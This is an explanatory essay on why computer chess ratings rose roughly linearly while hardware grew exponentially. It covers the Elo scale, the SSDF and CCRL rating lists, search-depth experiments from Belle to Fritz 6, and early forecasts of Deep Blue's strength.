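# The Linear Rise of Computer Chess Ratings and the Exponential Growth of Hardware

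## What the ratings measure and what the straight line claims

Chess programs, like human players, have ratings. Hobbyists run games between programs and use the results to compute each program's rating on the Elo scale, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for the United States Chess Federation around 1960. Most graphs of progress in computer chess use the rating list that the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), an amateur club, has published since 1984.

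The best machine on the list in 1984, the Novag Super Constellation, had a rating of 1631. *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) gives 3558 for the leader in July 2020, the free program Stockfish 11. That is a gain of 1927 points in about 36 years, or about 54 a year. The first program above 3600, Lc0 0.29.0 with 3610, appeared in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023). The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014, but it is on the scale of the world chess federation FIDE, which does not match the Swedish one exactly.

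The computers changed far more than the ratings. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Super Constellation* page, the 1984 machine had an 8-bit processor running at 4 MHz and 4 KB of working memory. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020) lists SSDF's newest test computer with an eight-core AMD processor at 3.6 GHz and 16 GB of memory. Each core ran at 900 times the clock speed, there were eight cores instead of one, and the memory was four million times as large. These ratios understate the change, because a modern processor also does more work in each clock cycle. The puzzle is why this exponential growth in computing power raised ratings by only roughly the same number of points each year.

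### The Elo scale

An Elo rating means nothing by itself. The difference between two ratings carries the meaning, because it predicts a score. In chess a win counts one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing, and the expected score E is the share of the points that a player should collect over many games. For a player with a lead of D rating points over the opponent, the formula in common use is

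E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

When two sides have equal ratings, each has an expected score, E, of 50%. With a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, ten to that power is 0.562, and E for the stronger side is 1/1.562, or 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 1/1.316, or 76%, and a lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or 91%. A score of 64% over a hundred games can mean 64 wins and 36 losses or 28 wins and 72 draws, and both results count the same on the rating scale.

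Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, used a slightly different curve. He assumed that a player's performances are normally distributed around an average, with a standard deviation of 200 points, and his table gives 64%, 76% and 92% for the same leads. The two curves differ noticeably only when the players' ratings are far apart.

Federations correct a player's rating after each event by the rule

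new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

where K sets how much a single game counts. One of Elo's worked examples is the Hungarian grandmaster Lajos Portisch, who came to the 1975 tournament at Wijk aan Zee with a rating of 2635. His 15 opponents averaged 2527. A lead of 108 points predicts 65%, or 9.75 points out of 15, and Portisch scored 10.5. With K at 10 he gained 7.5 points. A player who scores exactly what the formula predicts gains nothing, however many games that player wins.

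A fixed version of a program does not get better or worse with age, so the makers of engine lists have no reason to give old results less weight. They treat all its games as one sample and look for the rating that fits the score. SSDF takes the opponents' average rating and adds the lead that corresponds to the program's percentage score. In the match results that Sandin and Haworth printed, Stockfish 11 scored 252 points from 330 games, or 76.4%, against opponents with an average rating of 3354. That percentage corresponds to a lead of 204 points, which gives a rating of 3558. The 95% interval ran from 3516 to 3606, a width of about two years of normal progress.

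The zero of the scale is arbitrary. If a federation added 1,000 points to every rating on its list, the differences between ratings would stay the same, and so would the predictions. Elo classed his system as an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, and wrote that he had inherited the tradition of using 2000 as the mark of a strong club player. The Super Constellation, a chess computer rated 1631 in Sweden, was "officially rated 2018" in the United States, according to an article on schaakcomputers.nl. The choice of zero still affects the ratings of present-day engines. In one weekly update from the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a volunteer group, Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gave Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for games from shuffled starting positions. Pohl (2026), who runs an independent list, fixes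 Stockfish 19 at 3905 and warns that engine chess no longer has "realistic" human numbers.

In a 1995 Q&A, SSDF explained that its members had played several hundred games between computers and humans in serious tournaments and had used the results to set the level of the list "according to Swedish conditions". It estimated that American ratings were about 150 points higher. The Chessprogramming wiki records that SSDF lowered the whole list several times in the 1980s, including by about 70 points in 1989, and by another 100 in 2000 because the top ratings looked too high compared with those of human players. A graph of the ratings as SSDF published them each year therefore has a step down in 2000 that comes from this adjustment, not from a change in the programs.

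Ratings are also less reliable for very large differences. SSDF avoids matches between opponents more than 400 points apart, since one side would win nearly every game and the result would carry almost no statistical information. The 1927 points between the Super Constellation and Stockfish 11 are thus a sum over a chain of intermediate opponents, with at least five links. Taken literally, the difference means that the Super Constellation would score about one and a half points in 100,000 games against Stockfish 11, but nobody will play enough games to test this. By 1995 SSDF had also noticed that the gap between the top and bottom of its list shrank as more games came in, and it suspected a flaw in Elo's system. These problems don't much affect comparisons between neighbours on the list, but they are a reason for caution about a total that spans decades.

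### How a program chooses a move

The engine is the part of a chess program that picks the moves. It tries each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, building a tree of possible continuations. It has to stop somewhere, so at the ends of the tree it evaluates the position, using a formula (in recent engines, a small neural network) to turn the pieces on the board, the safety of the kings and similar features into a single number. The engine then works backwards through the tree, keeping the highest number when it is its own turn and the lowest when it is the opponent's, on the assumption that the opponent will find the most damaging reply. It plays the move with the highest resulting number.

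A ply is one move by one side, and engine programmers measure search depth in plies. A node is a position the engine visits. If every position offered 30 legal moves, a two-ply search would end in 900 positions, a three-ply search in 27,000 and a four-ply search in 810,000. Engines can skip most of these branches because they can prove, or at least have good reason to expect, that searching them would not change the choice of move. Each additional ply still multiplies the work by a roughly constant factor, called the effective branching factor. The Chessprogramming wiki notes that search time is about proportional to the number of nodes, and the number of nodes is this factor raised to the power of the depth.

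Suppose the factor is 6. Then a computer six times as fast sees one ply further in the same time, one 36 times as fast sees two plies further, and one 216 times as fast sees three. If each extra ply adds about the same number of rating points, then each sixfold increase in speed does too. This rule is the logarithmic link. In 1995 SSDF put the gain at about 70 points for each doubling of the clock speed, and it had found the same about ten years earlier on much weaker machines. Some people told the club that certain programs gain more from speed than others, but it replied that the differences in its data could well be statistical noise.

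### What the Swedish list records

SSDF members play the test games at home on their own computers, and the club accepts no results from outsiders or from testers with a commercial interest in computer chess. By the end of 1994, 132 testers had played more than 40,000 games. They entered most of the moves by hand until software for automatic matches arrived that November. By July 2020 the list covered 153,481 games by 391 "computers", each meaning a program together with the machine it runs on.

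SSDF plays its games under the conditions of a serious human tournament, with two hours for the first 40 moves. In 1995 a match normally had 20 games. SSDF tries to test each new program against varied opponents, including old ones, because programmers tune their opening libraries against current competitors and seldom own the older programs. A program may use its own opening library. It may also calculate during its opponent's turn, so each match needs two computers.

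The machines themselves were whatever the testers owned. In 1993 and 1994 about half of those with PCs had a processor at 33 MHz and half had one at about 66 MHz, and SSDF gave the strongest new programs to the people with the faster ones. In 1995 a few had already moved on to 90 MHz Pentiums. Then came a 1.2 GHz Athlon, a four-core Intel Q6600 at 2.4 GHz and the eight-core AMD. Each entry on the list names both the program and the computer, so the same engine can appear twice. In July 2020 ten engines had a rating on both the AMD and the older Intel machine:

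| Engine | On the AMD 1800X | On the Intel Q6600 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 9 | 3484 | 3444 | 40 |
| Komodo 12.3 | 3454 | 3436 | 18 |
| Stockfish 8 | 3427 | 3411 | 16 |
| Komodo 11.01 | 3397 | 3340 | 57 |
| Deep Shredder 13 | 3357 | 3295 | 62 |
| Booot 6.3.1 | 3356 | 3295 | 61 |
| Vajolet2 2.8 | 3299 | 3280 | 19 |
| Arasan 21.2 | 3279 | 3251 | 28 |
| Wasp 3.5 | 3223 | 3170 | 53 |
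| Deep Hiarcs 14 | 3222 | 3188 | 34 |

The newer computer raised ratings by 39 points on average. The gains ranged from 16 to 62 points, but most of these ratings have error margins of 20 to 45 points, so the spread may be largely due to chance. On the same AMD machine, Stockfish rose from 3427 in version 8 to 3558 in version 11, so hardware did not contribute to that gain.

A graph of the best rating in each year combines the effects of faster hardware and better software without separating them. The clearest example is 2008, when SSDF introduced the Q6600 computers just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the Swedish SSDF ratings jumped that year by as much as four years of normal progress. Lists that had kept their old hardware also jumped, but by less, so faster machines and better software probably both contributed.

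The same study describes the Swedish games as played on "standard hardware", a phrase it took from Wikipedia, which is misleading if read as one standard for the whole period. SSDF wrote in 1995 that PCs differed so much that it could not enforce a standard even among machines with the same processor. A second well-known graph, Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024), is not an independent check. Its compilers read the points up to 2019 by hand from a Chess.com video, whose numbers came mainly from SSDF, and took the later points from SSDF's published lists.

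### A list tied to one reference machine

CCRL began in 2005, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. Its testers also use their own computers, but a tester with a faster computer gives the engines less time. Under CCRL's original testing conditions, each tester ran the speed test built into Crafty 19.17. The reference computer, an AMD Athlon, finished the test in 48 seconds, and engines running on it got 40 minutes for 40 moves. Other computers' time limits were scaled in proportion, so a computer that needed 55 seconds got 40 × 55/48, or about 46 minutes, and an overclocked machine that finished in 28 seconds would have got about 23.

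The group has since changed its reference machine to an Intel i7-4770K and its speed test to Stockfish 10, and it shortened the allowance to 15 minutes. It had earlier described 40 minutes on the old machine as roughly equal to 15 on a modern one, so the amount of computing per move stayed about the same. Newer processors alone should therefore not have raised the top ratings since 2005, and the rise mainly reflects better software.

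Some hardware differences still affect the ratings. The speed test uses one processor core, so engines that can use four or eight cores keep that advantage, though they are listed under separate entries such as "8CPU". Engines with large neural networks run on graphics cards, and a test of an ordinary processor can't adjust for differences between the two kinds of hardware. CCRL also uses versions of the engines compiled for the newer instructions of recent processors, where they exist. A program that benefits from these more than Stockfish 10 does gets a little extra computing that the test doesn't correct for. Using only the single-core entries would reduce the effect of hardware on the ratings.

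Other differences make the two lists hard to merge. CCRL does not let engines think on the opponent's time or use their own opening libraries, and it starts games from common openings of at most 12 moves a side. SSDF ratings partly reflect the quality of each engine's opening library, and SSDF games allow eight times as long for the first 40 moves, an average of three minutes per move. CCRL has more games, with 1,961,809 by 2,782 programs in its blitz list alone as of May (CCRL, 2026). For the 1980s and 1990s, however, the only ratings are of the SSDF kind, which combine hardware and software in one number.

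### Three claims in one line

People who speak of the linear rise of computer chess ratings usually mean that the ratings rise in a straight line, that faster computing explains the rise, and that the line continues past the human world champion's rating without bending. Any one of these claims could be true even if the other two were false.

AI Impacts assumed a linear trend from the look of the data before it measured any jumps, but a few dated ratings raise doubts. In early 1995 SSDF rated Genius 3.0, running on a 90 MHz Pentium, at 2440. Ratings rose about 80 points a year from the Super Constellation to Genius, 44 a year from Genius to Stockfish 11 (48 if one puts back the 100 points that SSDF removed in 2000), and about 18 a year from Stockfish 11 to Lc0 in May 2023. Single programs with wide error margins make poor end points, and the last interval is short. Still, the rate varied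 a good deal around its average of 54 points a year, so anyone claiming that the line is straight needs to state over which years and within what tolerance. And because the Elo scale is built on the odds of winning, a straight line in Elo may not be a straight line in anything else one cares about.

At SSDF's figure of 70 points per doubling, computers that double in speed every 18 months would add 47 points a year, and computers that double every two years would add 35. Either rate is close enough to the observed slope that hardware alone could seem to explain it. But steady software improvements on unchanging computers would also produce a straight line, and Stockfish gained 131 points on a single machine, so software contributes something. The dispute is over how much each contributes. Settling it requires running old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones, or finding a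 rating list that holds the hardware fixed.

The human champion's rating has no special place in the formula, and a 100-point lead gives a program the same expected score at 1700 as at 3500. The line could still bend there if the sources of progress changed once programs had beaten the best human, which most people date to the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov in 1997. Such a bend is hard to measure. The year in which the line crosses the champion's rating depends on the arbitrary zero of the scale. At 50 points a year, SSDF's 100-point cut in 2000 moves the crossing by two years. By 1995 the club already found it hard to arrange meaningful games against humans, so the ratings that matter most for this question come from games between programs. The choice of zero would not affect a change of slope if the zero stayed fixed, but the cut in 2000 moved it. In a graph of the published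 ratings, the cut looks like a two-year stall three years after Deep Blue's match, just where one would look for a bend.

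## 1970s to 1983: why doubling the speed adds a fixed number of points

The logarithmic link between computing and rating follows from arithmetic only in part. Arithmetic shows that search depth grows with the logarithm of the computing, but the rules of chess don't imply that each extra ply is worth about the same number of Elo points. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured the value of a ply with his chess machine Belle in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

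### How pruning shrinks the tree

A typical position offers between 30 and 40 legal moves. Alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip most of the resulting tree without changing which move it chooses. Suppose the program has examined one candidate move and found that the opponent's best reply leaves the game level. It then tries a second move and finds that the first reply it checks wins a knight for the opponent. The program can skip the other 30 or so replies, because the second move is already worse than the first, even if the opponent has a stronger reply. Alpha is the score the program can already guarantee for itself, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold it to. A position that scores outside these limits can't affect the final choice.

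The saving is largest when the program looks at the best moves first. Regan works out this best case in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. To reject a bad move, the program needs only one strong reply to it, but to confirm a good move it has to check every reply. With perfect ordering these two cases alternate down the tree, so every two plies multiply the work by the number of legal moves, and each ply multiplies it on average by the square root of that number. With 30 to 40 legal moves, that is a factor of 5.5 to 6.3 per ply. With 36 legal moves, a full four-ply search ends in 1.7 million positions, while a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search to the same depth ends in a few thousand.

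Programs can get close to this. They search to one ply, then start again and search to two, then three, using the ranking from each round to order the moves in the next. They try a move early if it has just refuted a similar position, and they store their evaluations to reuse when a different order of moves leads to the same position. Regan puts the resulting effective branching factor at about 6. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that the chess master David Levy and the computer scientist Monroe Newborn arrived at the same figure.

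Later programs got the factor below 2 by searching low-ranked moves less deeply than the others and by cutting a line short if one side would still be winning after giving up its turn. Either shortcut can hide a good move, which alpha-beta never does.

### From plies to years

Let N be the number of nodes a program can visit in its time for one move, b the effective branching factor and d the depth. Then

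N = c × b^d

where c is a constant for extra work, such as following a series of captures to its end. Solving for the depth gives

d = (log N − log c) / log b

When N doubles, d rises by log 2 / log b. That is 0.41 of a ply if b is 5.5 and 0.39 if b is 6, whatever the depth was before. Now suppose that each ply adds g Elo points. The gain per doubling, G, is then

G = g × log 2 / log b

If computing doubles every T years, t years bring t/T doublings, and the rating after t years is

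R(t) = R(0) + (G / T) × t

The rating therefore rises in a straight line with a slope of G/T points a year. Computing power grows exponentially with time, but the tree grows exponentially with depth, so the search depth grows linearly. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (Prost, 2012) gives the same explanation for the linear rise and takes its figure of 200 points per ply from Thompson's work. With a branching factor b of 6, 200 points per ply is equivalent to 77 points per doubling, or 39 points a year if computers double in speed every two years.

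The derivation assumes that b, g and T all stay the same, but programmers spent decades trying to lower b. Lowering it from 6 to 4 turns an eight-ply search into one of more than ten plies on the same computer, which looks the same on a graph as a faster machine. Each ply may also add fewer points in the new program, because it skips more of the tree. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* page reports tests by the programmer Ed Schröder with his engine ProDeo, whose branching factor he puts at roughly 2, so each extra ply doubles the search time. At 200 points per ply, a doubling would therefore add 200 points. Schröder, who posts as Rebel in *Diminishing return*, measured 93 points for 15 plies against 14, from about 100 games. Points per ply are therefore comparable only between programs that search in a similar way, while points per doubling are easier to compare across different programs.

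### Newborn's rule and the Belle matches

Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, traces the first attempts to relate strength to computing back to 1978. James Gillogly, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, plotted playing strength against machine power on a logarithmic scale and named the result the "technology curve". That year Newborn also compared several programs' tournament ratings with the number of nodes each searched in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move. His rule was that a brute-force program, one that examines every line to a set depth, gains 100 points each time its speed doubles. If each extra ply multiplies the number of nodes searched by b = 5.5, this comes to 246 points per ply, which Newborn and others rounded to 250.

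But Newborn's programs differed in more than speed. A team with access to a very fast computer might also have written a better program, in which case some of the rating gain attributed to speed would have come from better programming. Thompson avoided this problem by making Belle, the machine he and Joe Condon had built in 1977, play against itself with the same chess knowledge on both sides but different search depths. By 1980, Belle's special circuits could examine 160,000 positions per second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*.

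In the first experiment, which he published in 1982, each match had 20 games between one version and another that searched a single ply deeper. The depths ran from 3 to 8, which makes five matches and 100 games. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, and the four-ply version scored 5.5 against the five-ply version. To turn such a score into a rating difference, one runs the Elo formula backwards:

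D = 400 × log10(w / (1 − w))

Here w is the winner's share of the points. A score of 16 out of 20 gives w = 80%, w/(1 − w) = 4 and D = 241. A score of 14.5 out of 20 gives D = 168. Heinz calculated an average of 246 points per ply over the five matches, with no sign of a decline at any depth. At b = 5.5, a ply takes 2.46 doublings, so each doubling adds 100 points. Newborn had already reached the same number from tournament results.

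In the second experiment, from 1983, Condon and Thompson played every version from 4 to 9 plies against every other, in 15 matches of 20 games each. The average gain was 217 points per ply, or 88 per doubling. This time the gain seemed to shrink near the top. Grace, citing Levy and Newborn, reports that each level added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above that, from about seven levels on. Condon and Thompson wrote that Newborn's rule held from four to six plies and that ratings then grew more slowly than it predicted. They left any major conclusions to the reader.

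In the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005), Thompson recalled a gain of a hundred points per doubling. He expected the curve to flatten eventually, but it was still so steep that nobody could tell where. He had also estimated, using calculations he called "fake-y", that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. Belle easily searched eight plies and played at about 2300, while the world champion was then rated about 2700. The estimate therefore implies a gain of about 400 points over four or five plies, or 80 to 100 per ply. That is less than half of what Belle had gained per ply in the experiments, so the estimate already included a good deal of flattening.

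### What twenty games can show

The trouble with these experiments is the number of games. The standard error of a score w over n games is

s = √(w × (1 − w) / n)

For Belle's 80% over 20 games, s is 0.089. The 95% range extends 1.96s on either side, from 62% to 98%, so the true lead could be anywhere from about 90 to 640 Elo points. For the 14.5 points scored in the next match, the range is 20 to 430 Elo points. With ranges this wide, the difference between 241 and 168 doesn't show whether the gain was shrinking.

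Heinz notes that the formula understates the possible error when either side has four points or fewer, which applies to the first of these matches. But the formula also overstates the error by counting every draw as half a win and half a loss, when draws actually make results less variable than that. Haworth's *Self-Play* corrects for this by subtracting a quarter of the draw rate from w × (1 − w) before dividing by n. If three games in ten were draws, the range for the first match would narrow to between 125 and 445 points, which is still far too wide to detect a decline of a few dozen points from one ply to the next.

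The average is more certain than the trend. Treated as a single match of 100 games, the first experiment gives 246 points per ply, with a 95% range of about 170 to 350. Playing every version against every other gives more games, but many of them add almost no information about the rating gap. At 217 points per ply, the nine-ply version is almost 1,100 points stronger than the four-ply version and should win practically every game. A score of 20 out of 20 fits a lead of 800 points about as well as one of 1,500.

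Other researchers repeated the experiment with their own programs over the next 14 years. Heinz collected the results:

| Program | Year | Depths in plies | Average gain in Elo | Games in all | Games per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | 3–8 | 246 per ply | 100 | 20 |
| Belle | 1983 | 4–9 | 217 per ply | 300 | 20 |
| TechMate | 1988 | varied time | 156 per doubling | 6,882 | 32 to 1,367 |
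| Hitech | 1990 | 4–9 | 195 per ply | 1,056 (with Lotech) | 16 |
| Lotech | 1990 | 4–9 | 232 per ply | 1,056 (with Hitech) | 16 |
| Zugzwang | 1994 | varied speed | 109 per doubling | 450 | 50 |
| Phoenix | 1996 | 3–9 | 228 per ply | 120 | 20 |
| The Turk | 1997 | 3–9 | about 200 per ply | 480 | 80 |

The average gains for a full ply are surprisingly close, between 195 and 246 points, but the trends conflict. Hitech's gains may have weakened from six plies on, and TechMate's weakened slightly at long thinking times, where there were few games. Zugzwang kept gaining through nine doublings of speed, and The Turk's gains grew from six plies on. Heinz concluded that none of these experiments could measure a difference in strength with confidence, and that a study of diminishing returns needed at least 1,000 games per match.

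Two versions of the same program also share the same weaknesses, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. The version that searches deeper finds everything the other finds and a little more, so it may win more often than it would against a different program with other weaknesses. SSDF, which played different programs against each other, estimated the gain at 70 points per doubling, compared with 88 and 100 for Belle. Self-play may not explain the whole gap, because the programs and machines also differed.

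### The slowdown above 2000

In hindsight, the limit set by perfect play looks like a weak explanation for the apparent slowdown at 2000 in Belle's second experiment. Such a limit must exist, since a program that never makes a mistake has nothing to gain from searching another ply. Newborn accepted this and thought the open question was how fast the curve would approach the limit. But engines on the Swedish list later passed 3500, and even allowing for a difference between the rating scales, a program at 2000 still had most of its possible improvement ahead. A distant limit could gradually reduce the gains along the whole curve, but it would hardly cause a bend at 2000.

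Another argument for a constant gain comes from Levy and Newborn, who reported that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs rose 200 points with each level of depth they gained from faster hardware. Grace doubts this because it implies that software contributed roughly nothing in 11 years, which she finds implausible. The best programs were also rated above 2000 for most of the period, where the Belle results would predict a smaller gain. It seems more likely that better programs made up for a shrinking return on depth, but the historical figures would look the same if the return were constant and software had not improved. SSDF's observation that a doubling was worth about as much in 1995 as ten years earlier is better evidence for a constant gain, but the club gave no error margin.

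In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (1997), Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to explain why additional plies brought smaller and smaller benefits in Othello and checkers, while in chess a program searching one ply deeper than its opponent kept scoring roughly 80%. According to Heinz, they argued that the decline in chess was hidden because programs still made so many mistakes and self-play games lasted so long. In a long game, the deeper searcher needs to exploit only a few of its opponent's errors, and weak programs make many. Heinz thought the explanation was worth pursuing but doubted that their evidence would pass a strict statistical test.

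In 1985 Newborn tested deeper search without playing games. He had Belle search 447 positions to 11 plies and recorded how often each new ply changed its choice of move, assuming that the new choice was usually better. The results closely matched Thompson's. When he and the programmer Robert Hyatt repeated the test in 1997 with Hyatt's program Crafty, on 347 positions and to 14 plies, the choice still changed about 15% to 17% of the time at each ply from 9 to 14, with hardly any decline. Heinz got about 15% with his own program DarkThought at depths up to 16. These tests need little computation, but switching between two equally good moves wins no points, so the gain in Elo can fall even if the rate of change stays steady. Guid and Bratko later ran such tests with three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games, and found that the diminishing returns depended on the value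 of the position and the quality of the program's evaluation function.

### Three thousand games per match

Heinz finally played enough games. Starting in December 1999, he used several PCs at MIT, with processors of 300 to 500 MHz, to run the commercial program Fritz 6 against itself at depths from 5 to 12 plies. Each opening served for two games with colours reversed. As a check he first matched two identical eight-ply versions, and after 2,500 games White had 51.4% of the points, so neither the engine nor its opening book gave one side much of an advantage. By the end he had 3,000 games for each match. Haworth published the final figures in 2003:

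| Plies | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 71.5% | 159 |
| 7 v 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 72.5% | 169 |
| 8 v 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 68.8% | 137 |
| 9 v 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 68.4% | 134 |
| 10 v 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 65.9% | 115 |
| 11 v 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 62.9% | 92 |
| 12 v 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 61.8% | 84 |

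The gain per ply halved between 7 and 12 plies. Haworth put the confidence at above 99.9% that the winner's score was falling, both for every second match from 6 to 12 plies and for every second match from 7 to 11. The deeper version drew games that it would have won at lower depths, but it did not lose more often. Neither Haworth nor Heinz could explain why.

So returns do diminish, at least for Fritz 6 against itself. This doesn't prove that Belle's slowdown was real, because 20-game matches were too short to detect a decline as small as Fritz's and could just as easily have produced one by chance. The two programs' plies also aren't equivalent, because Fritz extended some lines beyond the set depth and cut others short. Its gain of 137 points for the eighth ply is well below Belle's average.

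A shrinking gain per ply need not be the start of a plateau, since ratings may be following a curve that flattens but keeps rising. The Chessprogramming wiki records the view that 6 plies against 5 should be compared with 12 against 10, because both give the deeper side a fifth more depth. In Fritz's results the first advantage is worth 159 points and the second 176, adding the gains from 10 to 11 plies and from 11 to 12. The gains from 5 plies to 10 total 714 points, and those from 6 to 12 total 731, as if each doubling of depth were worth about 700 points. On that curve the gain per ply keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. However, the seven results fit equally well if the gain falls by 14 points with each ply, which would bring it to zero at about 18 plies. The experiment doesn't go deep enough to distinguish between the two.

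If either curve is right, exponential hardware growth alone doesn't explain a linear rise in ratings. With a constant branching factor, every five extra plies take the same number of doublings of speed, and so the same number of years. But if doubling the depth is worth 700 points, going from 5 to 10 plies adds 700, the next five plies add about 410, and the five after that add about 290. Ratings that rose through faster hardware alone would therefore rise more and more slowly, and programmers would have to supply a growing share of the points to keep the rise linear.

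## 1984 to 1997: the line is plotted and extended to the world champion

Belle's self-play matches showed how much an extra ply of search raised a program's rating, but predicting when a machine would beat the world champion required dated ratings of real programs on the human scale. Several people collected such ratings, often from each other's charts.

### Four versions of the line

In 1994 L. Stephen Coles plotted two lines on a graph in *Computer Chess*, an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's. The line for the best computers rose 40 points a year, or 800 points in 20 years. The line for the best humans rose 2 points a year, which he attributed to rating inflation. The lines met in 1997 at a rating of 2820, give or take 10 points.

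That tolerance barely constrains the date, because the human line is so flat that moving the crossing by five years changes its height by only 10 points. Coles's line for computers was also too high. To reach 2820 in 1997, it had to be at about 2660 in 1993, but he rated Deep Thought II, the strongest machine of the time, at "2,550-plus". If the computer line starts from 2550 in 1993 and both slopes stay the same, the lines meet around the year 2000.

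The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a longer line in *Robot* (1998), from a rating of 800 in 1956 to above 2700 in 1997, a rise of about 46 points a year. Over the same period, he wrote, the number of move sequences a machine could explore grew ten-millionfold. That is 23 doublings, so each doubling would have added 82 points if speed alone explained the rise. But Moravec also credited a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions.

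The Swedish list tracked home computers, and its top rating rose by about 80 points a year in the first decade, twice as fast as Coles's line. Grace found a fairly steady rise of 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007, using the year-end leaders that Wikipedia had copied from the list. The rating probably rose faster at first because home computers were catching up with special-purpose machines. Belle had an American rating of 2203 in September 1983, according to Creative Computing (1984), and Deep Thought had 2552 by the summer of 1990, a rise of about 50 points a year. If American ratings were 150 points above Swedish ones, as SSDF estimated, Genius 3.0 on its Pentium would have had an American rating of about 2590 in early 1995. That would put home computers roughly five years behind the best special-purpose machine.

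In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser compiled a fourth series, of 19 machines and programs from 1965 to 2008, which Grace reprinted. He took ten of the ratings from Moravec's chart, three from a Computer Museum report and six from Wikipedia's copy of the Swedish list, and he removed a few others to avoid clutter. Because more than half the points are Moravec's, the series' agreement with his line does not confirm it. The series also changes scales partway, from ratings meant to match human ones to Swedish ratings of home computers.

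### How weak the early points are

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) looked for the sources of the early ratings that Moravec and Coles plotted and found none. Coles's graph shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, several years before any computer could play a complete game. Moravec's first point is apparently the program that Alex Bernstein and colleagues wrote for an IBM computer in the late 1950s. Its rating of 800 is one a human beginner might have, but other estimates for programs of the 1950s and 1960s go as high as 1200. If the first point should be 1200, the slope of Moravec's line falls from 46 points a year to 37.

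Programs that did play in tournaments had ratings based on very few games. Mac Hack, which Richard Greenblatt and colleagues wrote at MIT in the 1960s, had a best tournament performance of 1820 and an official American rating of about 1523, according to an account published by ChessBase. The choice between these figures moves Mac Hack on the plot by almost 300 rating points, or more than six years of progress on Moravec's line.

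Regan counts only a few hundred serious games between humans and the notable machines over 40 years, and at most about a dozen for each major version of a machine. The United States Chess Federation calls a rating provisional if it is based on 25 games or fewer. Deep Thought had played more games than most machines. By 1990 it had played 24 tournament games against grandmasters and international masters, and dozens more against weaker players.

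Regan got around the shortage of games by rating the moves themselves. He had a later engine, Rybka 3, judge each move, and compared the errors with those typical of humans at each rating. This gave ratings of 2120 ± 490 for Chess 4.7, the leading program of 1978; 2180 ± 300 for Belle in 1983; and 2850 ± 190 for Deep Blue in 1997. From Belle to Deep Blue, the rise is 48 points a year, with a margin of about 25. Regan concluded that the early estimates were basically right. His figures support a rise of roughly the size that Coles and Moravec drew, but the margins are too wide to distinguish 40 points a year from 50, or a straight line from a gentle curve.

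### Where the points of the 1980s came from

Grace objected that Levy and Newborn's historical figure of 200 rating points per ply left almost none of the rating gains to be explained by better software. The machines of the 1980s give some support to this objection.

Belle could search 160,000 positions per second and reached a rating of about 2200 in 1983. Hitech, built by Hans Berliner's group at Carnegie Mellon University, searched 120,000 per second and passed 2400 in 1988, so it was about 200 points stronger than Belle without searching faster. Deep Thought, from the same university, searched 750,000 per second, about six times as many as Hitech and enough to search one ply deeper. Its rating was 150 points higher than Hitech's, and its results at full speed were about 200 points higher.

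Only the second step fits Levy and Newborn's rule, and it fits almost perfectly. But it doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because Deep Thought also had a new way of following forced lines deeper than the rest of the tree. Two steps between a few machines are too little evidence to determine how much software contributed, but they show how a historical average of 200 points per ply could hide much of that contribution.

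### Working a forecast through

Feng-hsiung Hsu began Deep Thought as a graduate student, and by 1990 three of its builders had moved to IBM to design the machine that became Deep Blue. They explained their reasoning in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), using the same figures as Levy and Newborn. Each extra ply required searching six times as many positions and added 200 rating points, which comes to 77 points per doubling of the positions searched, compared with Newborn's 100.

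They planned for a billion positions per second, at least 1,000 times Deep Thought's speed. By their rule,

extra plies = log 1000 / log 6 = 3.86

extra points = 3.86 × 200 = 771

Deep Thought's results at full speed had been above 2600, so the forecast comes to nearly 3400, the figure Hsu and colleagues published. Newborn's rule would have given 3600, and a more cautious rule of 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, or 60 per doubling, would have given 3200. All three figures are far above Garry Kasparov's record rating, which Hsu and colleagues put about 500 points below their planned machine. They thought that speed alone would allow a serious challenge to him, and that with other planned improvements the machine would win, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

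After Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996, Horgan asked in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* why the project had not reached a predicted rating of 3200 by 1992. Chung-Jen Tan, the team's manager, answered that the project had taken longer than expected and that the goal for the match had been about 2800. Murray Campbell, who had worked on Deep Thought, said that readers had misinterpreted a graph and that the team had never predicted 3200. The 1990 article did give its figure of 3400 on the condition that the observed relation between speed and strength would hold.

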